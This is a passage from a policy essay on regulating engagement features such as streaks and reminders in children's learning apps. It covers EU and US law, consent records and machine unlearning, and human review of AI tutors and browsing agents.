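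Article 14 of the KIDS Act would cover AI companions and general conversational chatbots that minors can use, according to *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?* (Roeingh, 2026). Providers would have to avoid simulating relationships in ways likely to create emotional dependency, and to assess the risks before release. By default, a chatbot could not reuse information from a minor's earlier conversations unless safety required it.

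Roeingh points out that memory can protect a child as well as encourage attachment, for instance if the child mentioned suicidal thoughts the night before. A tutor also needs memory to return to yesterday's mistakes and space out practice. If Article 14 covered tutors, it might reduce learners' attachment to them but also make them worse at teaching. Whether it would cover them is uncertain, because Roeingh finds the boundaries of both categories hard to predict. A tutor that discusses only algebra seems unlikely to count as a general chatbot, but an animated character that chats with the learner in Spanish is a closer case.

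### How role rules fail

Even when a platform has the user's role right, an optimiser can still pressure the user through actions that the rule allows. Suppose staff or a language model write 100 new reminders and label them all as suitable for children, but two of them threaten a loss. If those two bring back 14% of children and the others 11%, the system learns to send those two, so nearly every reminder that children receive is mislabelled even though only 2% of the labels are wrong. Platforms should therefore check the messages they send most often, since a random sample from the catalogue would probably miss the problem.

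An app can also pressure a child through a parent. If it is barred from warning the child about a streak, it might tell the parent "Mia is about to lose her 120-day streak", and the parent then does the nagging. A rule that covers only messages to child accounts would allow this. Article 29 of the Digital Fairness Act is broader and would ban any conduct, including interface design, that undermines compliance with the Act's chapter on digital fairness (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026, *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*). The Commission could also add new deceptive designs to a blacklist without waiting for a new law.

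Broad wording makes evasion harder but also makes compliance harder to check. An inspector with access to the logs can establish in an afternoon whether an app sent reminders to children after 8 pm, but not whether it is "likely to create emotional dependencies". Roeingh notes that a child may return to a companion and find comfort in it without obvious harm, and that the same design may affect a 10-year-old and a 17-year-old differently. Dependency may also take months to develop, but a provider has to assess the risk before release. One solution is to combine a general standard with a list of banned designs, so that companies know what they must remove and regulators can still act against harmful new designs that aren't on the list.

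Even age checks that work burden adults, because a platform has to check them to find the children. Schmon (2026), writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argues in *EU Kids Act Won't Keep the Internet Accountable and Trustworthy* that the KIDS Act would expand intrusive age verification and undermine all users' privacy. In *Vier unbequeme Fragen an den Kids Act*, Meineck (2026) reports that the technology researcher Michael Veale warns that even harmless providers might have to check ages. Veale also thinks the Act could endanger children in difficult family situations. Such children may have good reasons not to want a parent in charge of their account.

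Small providers may have particular trouble complying. Hof (2026), in *The Platform, Singular*, observes that Mastodon and similar networks of independently run servers deliberately left out almost all the features that the Act targets, yet he thinks meeting all its requirements is almost impossible for them. A volunteer-run site for practising Welsh could be in a similar position if a law required proof of age regardless of the site's design.

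US state legislators have introduced nearly 100 bills on chatbot safety. *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026) criticises many of them for copying age verification and blanket bans from social media policy. It favours transparency, parental controls and safeguards against documented harms. Parental controls avoid the need for age checks, but they depend on parents knowing what their children use, and the French survey suggests that many don't.

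A platform can avoid most of this problem by removing the worst designs for everyone. It then needs to know a user's role only for the remaining choices, where a mistake matters less. This would also help adults, who can end up worse off under role rules if a company treats protecting children as permission to do as it likes with adults. The people who overused social media in the experiment with limit tools were adults. Under the Digital Fairness Act, personal circumstances can make someone vulnerable, as can age or disability. A recently bereaved learner with a long streak might qualify, but the platform couldn't easily find out about the bereavement.

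An off switch protects adults less than a safe default does. Stanciuc (2026), in *Digital Fairness Act*, lists an off switch for addictive features among the proposal's main measures. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, welcomes much of the proposal but argues that it leaves too much responsibility with users. That criticism is reasonable, because a person who has trouble closing an app at midnight is not well placed to search its settings. But some adults want features such as streaks, and a ban would take these away. Keeping pressure features off until the learner turns them on would protect the first group and still let the second use them.

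### Role rules in law

Legislators have written most of these rules with social media in mind, and their reach into learning products is uneven.

| Measure | Position in December 2026 | Learning products |
|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act, Article 28 | In force | Only those that count as online platforms, with small firms exempt |
| EU KIDS Act | Proposal | Exempts some educational services and has no category for learning apps |
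| EU Digital Fairness Act | Proposal | Covers apps that companies offer to consumers |
| UK children's code | In force | Covers consumer apps and some school products |
| Meta's settlement with 47 states | Agreed in August 2026 | None |

Since 2024, Article 28 of the Digital Services Act has required online platforms open to minors to ensure a high level of privacy, safety and security for them. In July 2025 the Commission published guidelines in which it recommends turning off, by default, features that can contribute to excessive use. Dreyer notes that the guidelines are not legally binding.

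Under the Act, an online platform is a service that stores information its users provide and spreads it to the public, unless this is only a minor part of another service. An app that offers only its own exercises is not an online platform, but one where learners publish flashcard sets for anyone to use probably is. A leaderboard in a language app seems to be a minor feature, so Article 28 may well not apply to the app's streaks and reminders.

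The KIDS Act comes closest to describing a streak. Article 9 would forbid social networks and video-sharing services to use designs that are intended or likely to encourage compulsive or excessive use by minors. Hof reports that it targets designs pushing minors to return regularly or more often, "including through penalties or loss of benefits". A streak that resets after a missed day fits that description well. The Act would also require these services to turn off engagement-based suggestions by default and give most weight to users' stated preferences.

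Article 9 of the KIDS Act would apply to a streak on a social network but not, on its face, to the same streak in a language app. Dreyer lists seven kinds of service that the Act covers, including social networks, online games, app stores and general chatbots, and none of them is a learning platform. He also lists exemptions for non-profit encyclopaedias and for educational and scientific repositories and services. The EU's 2019 copyright directive has a very similar list, in which educational repositories must also be non-profit. If the KIDS Act adopts that requirement, Khan Academy and CK-12 would have a good claim to the exemption and Duolingo would not.

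Duolingo might still fall outside the Act because its main service is lessons, even though it has friends and leagues. A regulator might be able to classify it as an online game because of its game elements, but that depends on a definition that Parliament and the member states may still change. Euronews' *The EU KIDS Act* (2026), an opinion piece by the lawyer Peter Caddock, warns that companies whose services are not aimed at children could also face new obligations.

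The Act would also affect learning on general platforms. Children aged 13 and 14 could have only a limited account on a social network or video-sharing service, set up by a parent and capped at an hour of use a day. Parents could shorten the hour but not extend it, even if the child used it to watch chemistry videos. Dreyer points out that the age limit applies to accounts, so it would not stop a pupil from watching a video open to everyone. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU proposes Kids Act banning social media for under-13s* that companies that broke the rules could face fines of up to 6%.

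The Digital Fairness Act is less specific about children but much more likely to apply to a commercial learning app. Article 10 would prohibit deceptive and manipulative interfaces for every trader with an online interface, whatever its business model. The proposal also treats continuing to use a service as a "transactional decision", the kind of choice that consumer law protects. Sibony and colleagues describe this as a clarification of how existing law has developed. It means that a design that manipulates a learner into another lesson could be unfair even if the app is free.

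The Act's reach is less certain in schools. It would govern dealings between traders and consumers, and a school that buys software is not a consumer. A vendor might argue that its customer is the school, even though pupils see the reminders. This would be an unfortunate gap, because pupils can't easily leave a product they have been assigned. The Act is also still a proposal on which Parliament and Council have yet to take positions, and it would apply only 12 months after entering into force.

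Britain's Age Appropriate Design Code, or children's code, took full effect in September 2021. It covers online services that under-18s are likely to use, including learning apps that families choose. It can also cover a product that a school provides if the vendor uses pupils' data for its own purposes, but not if the vendor uses the data only to carry out the school's educational tasks. A vendor that used pupils' practice logs to improve retention in its consumer app would find it hard to claim that exception.

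The code is a set of data protection standards, so it restricts engagement features mainly where they rely on personal data. Its guidance says services should let children take a break without losing progress, and should present the option to continue neutrally, without suggesting that children will lose out if they stop. The Last chance message suggests that they will. To deal with uncertainty about age, a service can either establish users' ages with a level of certainty that suits the risks or apply the children's standards to everyone.

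Meta's settlement binds only Meta. PBS News' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026) reported on 26 August that the company agreed to pay $17 billion and add stronger child-safety measures to Facebook and Instagram, ending a trial and the claims of 47 states. The settlement may influence what other companies consider safe to do, but a learning platform could keep a design Meta had given up without breaching it. The ABCmouse settlement did bind a learning company, but it concerned how parents could cancel a subscription, not what kept their children practising.

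## Consent as a limit on optimisation

In the reminder example, adults got the "Last chance" message only if they had asked for it. A consent rule like this lets people with different tastes get different treatment, which a ban can't do. But it protects learners only if they could have refused and knew what they were agreeing to, and on learning platforms both conditions are often doubtful.

### Five separate permissions

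Sign-up screens tend to ask for one agreement to everything. A learner could reasonably give different answers about five things a platform does.

| Action | Example | After a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting data | Storing which Spanish words the learner got wrong | The app deletes the answers when the session ends |
| Personalising content | Using those answers to choose exercises | The learner follows the standard course |
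| Optimising for engagement | Choosing whatever makes a return most likely | The system uses another objective or a fixed order |
| Sending reminders | A message at 7 pm | No messages |
| Experimenting | Showing a random half of learners a new animation | The learner keeps the current version |

Personalisation and engagement optimisation are easy to confuse because they can use the same practice log and even the same model. A learner may be happy for the app to work out which verbs they keep getting wrong, but not which message they find hardest to ignore. Apple's and Google's phone systems make an app ask before it sends notifications, but this blurs the distinction further because one permission can cover both a plain reminder and a picture of the app's mascot crying.

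Companies rarely ask learners to consent to experiments. Herold (2018) reported in *Pearson Tested 'Social-Psychological' Messages in Learning Software, With Mixed Results* that the education company Pearson had tested motivational messages on about 9,000 students at 165 colleges without asking for their consent. A learner who can refuse such tests still gets whichever version performs best. Individual consent therefore does little to limit optimisation through A/B tests, and a guardrail metric does more.

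Requiring consent for tests but not for releases could also lead companies to release changes untested to avoid asking. Meyer, Heck and colleagues (2019) found in *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments* that people often disapprove of a random comparison even when they would accept either option for everyone.

### A record the system can check

Consent can constrain software only if the platform stores it in a form that a program can read. Suppose Mia is 11 and her father signs her up for a language app on 1 September 2026. The app records the sign-up, his identity and the exact wording he saw.

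| Purpose | Agreed by | Valid until |
|---|---|---|
| Store practice answers | Father | 30 June 2027 |
| Choose exercises that help Mia learn | Father | 30 June 2027 |
| Send up to three reminders a week, before 7 pm | Father and Mia | 30 June 2027 |
| Choose the reminder most likely to bring Mia back | Father | 31 December 2026 |

Let C(u, t) be the set of actions for which user *u* has a valid permission at time *t*. An action is in the set only if a record covers its purpose, the person who agreed had the authority to do so, the permission has not expired, and nobody has withdrawn it. The system must then

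choose the action *a* that is in both A(r, c) and C(u, t) and has the highest R(a),

where A(r, c) is the set that the role rules allow. Because an action must be in both sets, Mia's father can't unlock a message that the platform forbids for all children. If the record is missing or the program can't load it, C(u, t) is empty and the app sends nothing.

The fourth permission in Mia's record differs from the others because it concerns the objective. Without it, the app may still send her a reminder but may not rank the reminders by R(a). The app could pick one at random or mention the words due for review.

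All this depends on narrow purposes. If the record said "improving your experience", nearly every action would pass the check.

### What a withdrawal changes

At 3 pm on 10 November, the app picks the reminder with the highest predicted return rate and schedules it for 6 pm. At 4 pm, Mia's father withdraws the fourth permission. If the app checks consent only when it chooses a message, Mia will still get that reminder. The app should check again just before sending and, if the permission has been withdrawn, substitute a message chosen in another way.

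The app also has to stop using Mia's responses to train the reminder system, while still using her answers to choose exercises. It can do this only if it labels stored data by purpose. Otherwise, her father can only allow everything or nothing.

Mia's past responses have already influenced the reminder scores. With a bandit algorithm like Duolingo's, the company can subtract her responses from the counts behind each score and recalculate. It has to do this before deleting her records, because afterwards it won't know what to subtract.

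Now suppose that in December her father withdraws everything. In a model like the first version of Birdbrain, the company can delete Mia's ability score at once, but her answers also shifted the difficulty estimates of the exercises she tried. Each later answer by someone else shrinks such a shift by a factor of about

1 − k × p(1 − p).

With a step size *k* of 0.1 and even odds of a right answer, the factor is 0.975, so after 100 more answers only about 8% of the shift remains. A neural network has no such simple separation. The surest remedy is to train it again without her data, but doing so for every withdrawal takes a lot of computation. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2021) proposed a method that needs less computation in *Machine Unlearning*. The company splits its data into, say, 20 parts, trains a model on each and combines the models' predictions. When someone withdraws,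 it retrains only the models that used their data. This loses some accuracy, because each model learns from fewer people.

European law doesn't automatically require any of this retraining. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), withdrawing consent doesn't make earlier use of the data unlawful. The person can then ask the company to erase their data if it has no other legal ground for keeping it. Whether a trained model still contains personal data depends on the model, according to a 2024 opinion from the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators.

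### Who can consent for a learner

Adult learners consent for themselves. For younger children in the United States, the main rule is the one that implements the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA). According to the FTC, since 2000 the rule has required certain websites and online services to obtain verifiable parental consent before they collect, use or disclose personal information from children under 13. "Verifiable" means that the company must take reasonable steps to establish that a parent is the one agreeing, for example through a card payment or a video call. COPPA doesn't protect learners aged 13 or older, such as a fourteen-year-old with a four-month streak in a Spanish course.

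The FTC amended the COPPA rule in 2025, and companies had until 22 April 2026 to comply with most of the changes (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Finalizes COPPA Rule* explains that companies must now ask parents separately about disclosing a child's data to third parties. GALA's *The FTC Finalizes Amendments to the COPPA Rule* reports that the FTC had also proposed to stop companies sending push notifications to children without verifiable parental consent, but it dropped this amendment, which mattered most for engagement. COPPA therefore lets parents accept a learning service without agreeing to the disclosure of their child's data, but it does not give them a separate choice about efforts to bring the child back to the service.

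The FTC lets schools consent in place of parents, provided that the company uses the data only for education. The agency had proposed to write this practice into the rule, but held back because the change might have conflicted with the Department of Education's planned changes to its own student privacy regulations, according to the FTC's *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule* (2025). The practice continues under older guidance.

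The leading case on that guidance is against Edmodo, which ran virtual classrooms for American schools until about September 2022. According to Hunton's *FTC Publishes Proposed Order Against Ed Tech Provider Edmodo*, the FTC alleged that Edmodo collected pupils' names, birth dates, phone numbers and other details, partly to provide advertising, without notifying parents directly or getting their consent. It was the first case in which the agency treated passing COPPA duties on to schools as an unfair practice. The 2023 settlement included a $6 million penalty, which the FTC suspended because Edmodo couldn't pay.

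Under the order, a school can still authorise data collection for teaching, but Edmodo can't make schools collect parents' consent on its behalf. It also can't use children's information for non-educational purposes such as advertising or building user profiles, the FTC announced. The order also narrows who may authorise collection, referring to an authorised employee of a single school, whereas Whiteboard Advisors note that district officials often authorise products today.

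The order also required Edmodo to delete models and algorithms that it had built with children's data without proper consent. *FTC Takes Action Against Education Technology Provider Edmodo* gives the deadlines as 60 days for the data and 90 days for the models. This goes much further than an ordinary withdrawal of consent under the GDPR because, according to the FTC, Edmodo never had valid permission. A vendor that trains an engagement model on data collected under a doubtful school agreement could lose the whole model, which is a better incentive to get valid consent than a penalty it can't pay.

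The order leaves room for argument about when engagement is educational. A homework reminder plainly is, but it is harder to say that of a model that learns from pupils which messages people can't ignore and then sends those messages to customers of the vendor's consumer app.

The GDPR sets a higher standard for consent than COPPA but requires consent less often. Consent must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, so silence and pre-ticked boxes don't count. The company must be able to prove that the person agreed, and withdrawing must be as easy as agreeing. When an online service relies on a child's consent, the child can give it alone from the age of 16, though countries can lower this to as young as 13. Below that age a parent must give or authorise it.

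A company can often rely on a legal ground other than consent, such as its legitimate interests, and a state school usually relies on its public duties. A European learning app might therefore optimise its reminders without asking learners for consent, as long as it can show that their interests don't outweigh its own. Learners can object afterwards, but most won't know that the app is optimising its reminders.

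Neither law requires a young child's own agreement, although the child receives the messages. A platform could require both parent and child to agree to features such as streaks, and let either of them switch those features off. The child should be able to refuse features that add pressure to practise, but not the practice itself, because some ten-year-olds would then stop doing Spanish altogether.

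### Parental consent for feeds

New York and California have extended parental consent beyond data to engagement-ranked feeds. New York's SAFE for Kids Act takes effect on 25 January 2027, under final rules that the state's attorney general released on 28 July 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *New York Publishes Final SAFE for Kids Act Rules*. Covered platforms will need a parent's verifiable consent to show anyone under 18 a feed personalised with information about the user or their device, and separate consent to send notifications about that feed between midnight and 6 a.m.

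On 23 November, NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Google and Meta, sued to block New York's rules on social media feeds. It argues that the state is interfering with how platforms arrange speech, and that adults who want a personalised feed will have to give up some privacy to prove their age (*NetChoice sues to block New York’s social media feed rules*, 2026).

California's SB 976 requires parental consent for personalised feeds and limits a minor's default feed to an hour a day. It also restricts notifications at night and during school hours (Los Angeles Times, *Newsom signs California bill to limit ‘addictive’ social media feeds for kids*, 2024). District Judge Edward Davila blocked the notification limits at the end of 2024, but in September 2025 a federal appeals court let most of the rest of the law go ahead (*Netchoice, LLC v. Bonta*, opinion by Judge Nelson, 2025).

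Meta, TikTok and YouTube then asked Davila to block the feed rules, and he refused on 5 August 2026. According to Stanciuc's *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law* (2026), he held that a platform expresses a value when it decides to remove posts about self-harm, but not when it predicts what will keep someone scrolling, so a personalised feed is "merely a mirror" of the user's interests. Google and Meta were still fighting the law in the appeals court in September, according to MediaPost's *California Battles Google, Meta Over Restrictions On Recommendations* (2026).

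Before that appeal was over, California passed a second law, AB 1709, which takes the decision away from parents of younger teenagers. From 1 January 2027, covered platforms may not give users under 16 personalised feeds or autoplay. Parental consent will then matter mainly for 16- and 17-year-olds. Common Sense Media, which sponsored the bill, says the attorney general can add other features to the ban. Governor Gavin Newsom, who signed the bill, said that parents "can't compete with the engineering" (Wiener, 2026, *Newsom signed 13 new laws to protect kids from technology*).

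Neither state designed its law for learning apps. New York's law covers services that display users' own content and get at least 20% of their user interactions from personalised feeds, according to Crowell & Moring's *New York Becomes First State to Restrict Addictive Social Media Features* (2026). A site where pupils browse a ranked feed of each other's flashcards might qualify, but an app that serves its own exercises would not. Even on a covered platform, New York's night-time limit would not apply to a streak warning sent at 10 pm, because the limit starts at midnight.

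### How much a yes is worth

Consent means little when the person giving it depends on whoever asks for it. In 2019 Sweden's data protection authority fined the municipality of Skellefteå 200,000 kronor because a school had used facial recognition to record the attendance of 22 pupils. The school had obtained consent, but the authority held it invalid because pupils depend on their school. The same problem arises when a school assigns a learning app. The school can give pupils a real choice about streaks and leagues by offering the same exercises without them, so that pupils who refuse are no worse off. It can't easily make the practice log optional, since the teacher needs to see who did the homework.

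Many people also accept the default on a consent form. In *Defaults, Framing and Privacy* (2002), Johnson, Bellman and Lohse asked people who had completed an online health survey whether they wanted to hear about more surveys. When people had to tick a box to be contacted, 48% agreed, but 96% were counted as agreeing when they had to tick a box to avoid contact. The form's wording therefore decided the answer for about half of them. The question was much like a learning app's request to send reminders.

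A low opt-in rate may understate how many people are willing. In *Do Defaults Save Lives?*, Johnson and Goldstein (2003) asked people to imagine they had moved to a new state and had to decide whether to be organ donors. When the default was not to donate, 42% chose to donate, compared with 82% when the default was to donate and 79% when there was no default. Opt-in had kept out nearly half of those who would have agreed if asked directly. The decisions were hypothetical, but they suggest that a platform should ask a plain question and wait for an answer, preferably after a few lessons, when the learner knows what a streak feels like.

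Longer notices won't make people better informed. Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2020), in *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, asked 543 university students to join a fictitious social network. About three-quarters skipped the privacy policy, and 98% missed a clause in the terms of service that required them to hand over their first-born child. Parents setting up a homework app are unlikely to be more careful. A single sentence shown when a feature first appears would probably inform them better.

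A company can also raise consent rates through the way it designs the request. *Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues, 2020) found that removing the "reject" button from the first page of a cookie notice raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points, though only 40 people took part. *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns* (Luguri and Strahilevitz, 2021) reports a much larger experiment, in which American adults could accept or decline a data protection plan. The plan was accepted by 11% of those who saw a neutral screen, 26% of those who saw mild dark patterns and 42% of those who saw aggressive ones. On those figures, the dark patterns caused nearly three-quarters of the acceptances in the aggressive version.

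An optimiser rewarded for a higher acceptance rate could arrive at such a screen by itself. Platforms should therefore keep consent screens out of A/B tests that aim for more acceptances. If they do test the screens, they could ask a sample of people a week later what they agreed to, and keep the version whose users answer most accurately.

Another problem is that few parents use parental controls. In January 2024 Evan Spiegel, the chief executive of Snap, told a US Senate committee that Snapchat had about 20 million teenage users in the United States and that about 400,000 of them, or 2%, had linked their accounts to a parent's. Nix (2024), in *Meta says its parental controls protect kids. But hardly anyone uses them*, reported that fewer than 10% of teenagers on Instagram had turned on parental supervision by the end of 2022. Some parents may be content with the standard settings, and others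 may not know that the controls exist.

The effect of this inaction depends on the default. If only 2% of parents act, at least 98% of children have a feature that is on by default, and at least 98% don't have one that is off by default. In practice, more parents would act when the feature is off, because the platform would have a reason to make it easy for them to say yes, and children would have a reason to nag them.

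### Off switches and bans

Domínguez de Olazábal, a policy adviser at the campaign network European Digital Rights, compares the Digital Fairness Act's off switches for features such as streaks and autoplay to cookie banners. Companies made the banners, a reasonable legal requirement, hard to get through, and the frustration became an argument against privacy law itself. She fears that the same will happen with off switches, and that companies will cite the switches as a defence when regulators accuse them of manipulation.

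She also points out that the European Commission considered turning such features off by default for everyone but rejected this, partly because it might disrupt business models and consumers' experience. Yet in the Commission's consultation, 58% of the respondents who supported EU action on addictive design favoured opt-in. These people chose to respond and already wanted action, so we can't infer from the figure what most Europeans would choose. The default experiments are better evidence for her argument because they show how many people never change a setting.

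The usual objection, from companies and advocacy groups alike, is that restrictions take away things people want. A Meta spokesperson told ABC News (*California governor signs laws aimed at protecting kids*, 2026) that personalisation helps teenagers explore their interests and helps the company show them content suited to their age. Writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, Mackey (2026) argues in *California’s “Addictive Feeds” Law Violates Teens’ First Amendment Rights* that SB 976 stops young people relying on tools that help them find and share speech. A fifteen-year-old who learns chemistry from recommended videos would lose a useful way of finding them.

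An off-by-default rule avoids most of this loss for adults, but not for teenagers who need a parent to turn the feature on, because the parent may refuse or never read the message. SB 976 leaves the final decision with parents, so NetChoice's complaint that it "usurps the role of parents" fits AB 1709 better.

AB 1709 also shows that a legislature can ban a feature without banning the product. It began as a complete ban on social media accounts for minors, and EPIC (2026), a privacy organisation, helped persuade lawmakers to restrict addictive features instead. The EFF still calls the result a ban on access. That seems overstated if a teenager can keep an account and follow friends, but it would be true in practice if a platform decided that an unpersonalised feed wasn't worth building. Features are easier to separate from the product on a learning app, because the lessons work without a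 streak.

### Matching the rule to the action

The choice between opt-in and opt-out depends on which mistake is worse, as it does when a platform is unsure of a user's age. Let *n* be the share of people who don't want a feature, *h* the harm to someone who has it unwillingly, and *b* the loss to someone who wants it and lacks it. If people on both sides are equally likely to leave the default alone, opt-in does less damage when

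n > b / (b + h).

Suppose 40% of adults don't want late streak warnings, and an unwanted warning is twice as bad as a missing one. Opt-in is then better if more than a third of adults don't want the warnings, so they should be opt-in even though most adults want them. For exercises that adapt to a learner's mistakes, perhaps 5% object, and the harm to each of them is about equal to the benefit that each of the others would lose. The threshold is then one half, so opt-out is better. Where the law requires prior consent, a platform can't use opt-out, regardless of this calculation.

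A third type of rule prohibits an action regardless of who consents. It suits actions that people can't freely refuse, whose risks they can't judge, or that would harm someone else. The following assignment of actions to rule types seems reasonable on present evidence.

| Action | Adult | Child at home | Pupil using an assigned product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing exercises to improve learning | Opt-out | Parent opts in | School decides |
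| Plain reminders | Opt-in | Parent and child opt in | School decides, within set hours |
| Streaks and leagues | Opt-in | Parent and child opt in | No consent possible |
| Late warnings about losing a streak | Opt-in | No consent possible | No consent possible |
| Choosing messages purely to bring people back | Opt-in | No consent possible | No consent possible |
| Comparing two ways of teaching a topic | Opt-out | Parent opts in | School agrees, parents can opt out |

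The table's strictest limits apply to pupils, whose agreement is the least free. A class league also affects children who never chose it, since a child can be promoted only if others finish lower. The entries for children at home are more debatable. If a trial found that late warnings did little harm and clearly improved learning, that would be a good reason to let families decide.

Opt-in permissions should also expire. An adult who asks for streak warnings in January to prepare for a June trip to Madrid may have no use for them in July. If the app asks again after the trip and gets no answer, the warnings should stop.

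## Human review of what the system does

Consent leaves the judgment to learners and parents, who can't see how an app works internally. A platform can also add a human in the loop, a person who can approve, change or stop what the system does. With the 10 pm streak warning, for example, an employee could read each message before it goes out, a parent could switch the warnings off after seeing a few, or a committee could decide whether the app should send late warnings.

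| Place for review | What the reviewer sees | What the reviewer can change | What the reviewer is likely to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving single actions | One message and the conversation around it | That message | Patterns across many messages |
| Overriding during use | What the system is doing now | What happens next | Options the system never showed, and anything it does unwatched |
| Deciding on objectives and releases | Average results from a test | The reward, the available options, and whether a change goes out | Harm to a small group, and anything nobody measured |

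A person who reviews messages one at a time might approve seven polite reminders in a day without realising that they all went to the same child. A release committee could notice this in the totals, but it might never read the messages.

### Approving each message

In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*, Google and Eedi (2025) tested human approval of each message from LearnLM, a Google language model tuned for teaching. The trial took place on Eedi, a mathematics platform that British schools use in lessons. It ran for seven weeks in May and June 2025 with 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 at five UK secondary schools.

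Pupils received help when they got the first question in a unit wrong. The researchers randomly assigned 91 pupils to receive pre-written hints and 74 to chat with a tutor. They then randomly assigned each chat to a human tutor alone or to LearnLM under supervision. In the supervised chats, LearnLM drafted every message, and one of 17 qualified teachers approved, edited or replaced it before the pupil saw it.

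The tutors approved 74.4% of the 3,617 drafts unchanged. The share rises to 76.4% if it includes drafts in which they edited only one or two characters, nearly always to delete or change an emoji.

| Pupil's result after help | Written hint | Human tutor | Supervised LearnLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right on the second attempt | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% |
| Right on any later question in the unit | 86.8% | 94.9% | 95.4% |
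| Right on the first question of the next unit | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% |

The gap of 5.5 percentage points on the next unit is the most interesting result, because pupils answered that question without help. The plausible range runs from −1.4 to +12.4 points, so supervised LearnLM probably did at least as well as the tutors, but its lead could be due to chance. The researchers counted only pupils who reached the next unit on the same day, so the result is weak evidence of what they remembered a month later.

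The trial can't show what the approval step added, because no pupils received LearnLM's drafts unreviewed, but the tutors' edits give some idea. About 44% of the edits changed the pace of the conversation, typically to let a pupil move on after finding the right answer. One tutor described LearnLM digging deeper while the child wanted to know, "Can I go now?" LearnLM's instructions already told it to let pupils leave if they asked. In such cases the tutors were removing what looks like padding, although some of the extra questions might have taught the pupil something.

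Google and Eedi also report that the tutors found no harmful drafts and only five with factual errors. But the tutors looked for errors among the drafts they had changed, so the count would leave out any mistake that a tutor had approved. Someone else could check a random sample of the approved messages to estimate how many errors the tutors missed.

### How long approval takes

After the trial, six tutors handled chats in a simulation while six others played pupils. Tutors could manage about 35 sessions an hour alone and 41 with LearnLM. Each chat took longer with LearnLM, but tutors managed more sessions because they could run more chats at once. A typical supervised session had about eight turns, so a tutor handling 41 sessions an hour has around 11 seconds for each draft.

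The same figures give the review time for one class. The 74 pupils in the tutoring group had 971 analysed sessions over seven weeks, or about 1.9 each per week. A class of 30 would therefore have about 56 sessions a week, and reviewing them would take

56 / 41.2 = 1.36 hours, or about 82 minutes.

The schools used Eedi for one hour a week, so a single supervisor could not keep up with the class during its lesson, let alone a teacher who was also teaching it. A teacher with five such classes would need nearly seven hours a week. Eedi avoided this by using remote tutors. Tutoring the class without AI would take about 95 minutes, so approval takes less labour than human tutoring but far more than letting a chatbot work alone.

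Checking a sample is cheaper. If a share *b* of messages break a rule, the chance that a random sample of *n* contains at least one of them is

1 − (1 − b)^n.

If *b* is 0.5%, a sample of 100 messages has a 39% chance of containing a breach, and a sample of about 600 has a 95% chance. Reviewing 600 messages at 11 seconds each takes less than two hours, and a whole school could share that work. However, pupils will have read the messages before they are reviewed.

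### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's suggestion without checking it properly. A high approval rate doesn't prove that reviewers have this bias, since good drafts deserve approval. A platform could test for it by adding known errors to drafts and counting how many the reviewers catch, with a second check to stop those drafts reaching pupils. If reviewers caught 70% of the planted errors and found seven real ones, the drafts would have contained about ten real errors in total, assuming the real ones were as easy to spot as the planted ones.

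*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) provides closer evidence on how people supervise software that faces dark patterns. It tested six agents, programs that click through websites on a user's behalf, on 16 tasks in mock shopping, social media and video sites. Each task contained one dark pattern, such as a pre-ticked box that shares the user's data. No agent explicitly recognised more than six of the patterns. Agents often avoided a pattern by accident, for instance by picking the first product with a reasonable price. When they noticed one, they often carried on anyway if avoiding it took extra steps.

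The researchers then asked 22 adults to do eight of the tasks themselves and to supervise OpenAI's Operator, the most careful of the six agents, on the other eight. Participants watched recordings of Operator. Letting a recording run counted as approval, and skipping it counted as disagreement.

Averaged over the 16 patterns, people avoided the manipulation 72% of the time when working alone and 85% of the time when supervising. Supervision raised the rate for ten patterns, left it unchanged for four and lowered it for two. The average combines very different results for the patterns that Operator could handle by itself and those on which it stopped to ask the user.

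| Patterns | People alone | People supervising Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 11 that Operator avoided without help | 90% | 98% |
| 5 on which Operator paused to ask | 33% | 54% |

People did worst on the decisions the agent handed back to them. Only a quarter of supervisors avoided creating an optional account, compared with 40% of people working alone. Each of the 16 rates comes from about 11 people, so only the broad pattern is reliable.

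Supervision also narrowed people's attention. Participants reported noticing no dark pattern in 66% of supervised tasks, compared with 59% of tasks they did alone. Several looked only at the product the agent picked, and one said, "I did not even see other ones." Thirteen had to guess why the agent made its choices. Much of the improvement came from people stopping the task when the agent did something unexpected, which can protect users even if they never identify the dark pattern.

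These agents date from 2025, and newer ones may handle the same sites better. The human lapses are more relevant to schools. A teacher who approves the exercise an app suggests may never see the ones it rejected. The app could show two alternatives and the reason for its choice, but teachers already have little time and would have more to read.

Every participant resisted false urgency and shaming, alone and when supervising. Those patterns most resemble late streak warnings and guilt messages. But participants were visiting mock websites for the first time and had no 120-day streak to lose, so people may find the same pressure harder to resist in an app they have used for months.

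### When the software overrules the learner

In some tutoring systems, the learner makes the choice and the software checks it, rather than the other way round. *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (Islam, 2026) compared two such systems with 104 students in an undergraduate computer science course. The students practised probability with a tutor called Pyrenees. For each of ten problems, they could choose to solve it alone, study a worked solution or work through it with the tutor, and the software could accept or replace their choice.

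One system had learned by imitation from 244 earlier students, with more weight on those who improved most. The other had learned to maximise learning gain, using records from 2,716 students. A third group had no choice and got the three formats at random.

| Result | Imitation | Maximising gain | Random format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student choices overridden | 28% | 67% | No choice |
| Final test score | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
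| Share of possible improvement achieved | 0.69 | 0.49 | 0.33 |
| Hours in the tutor | 1.52 | 1.11 | 1.44 |

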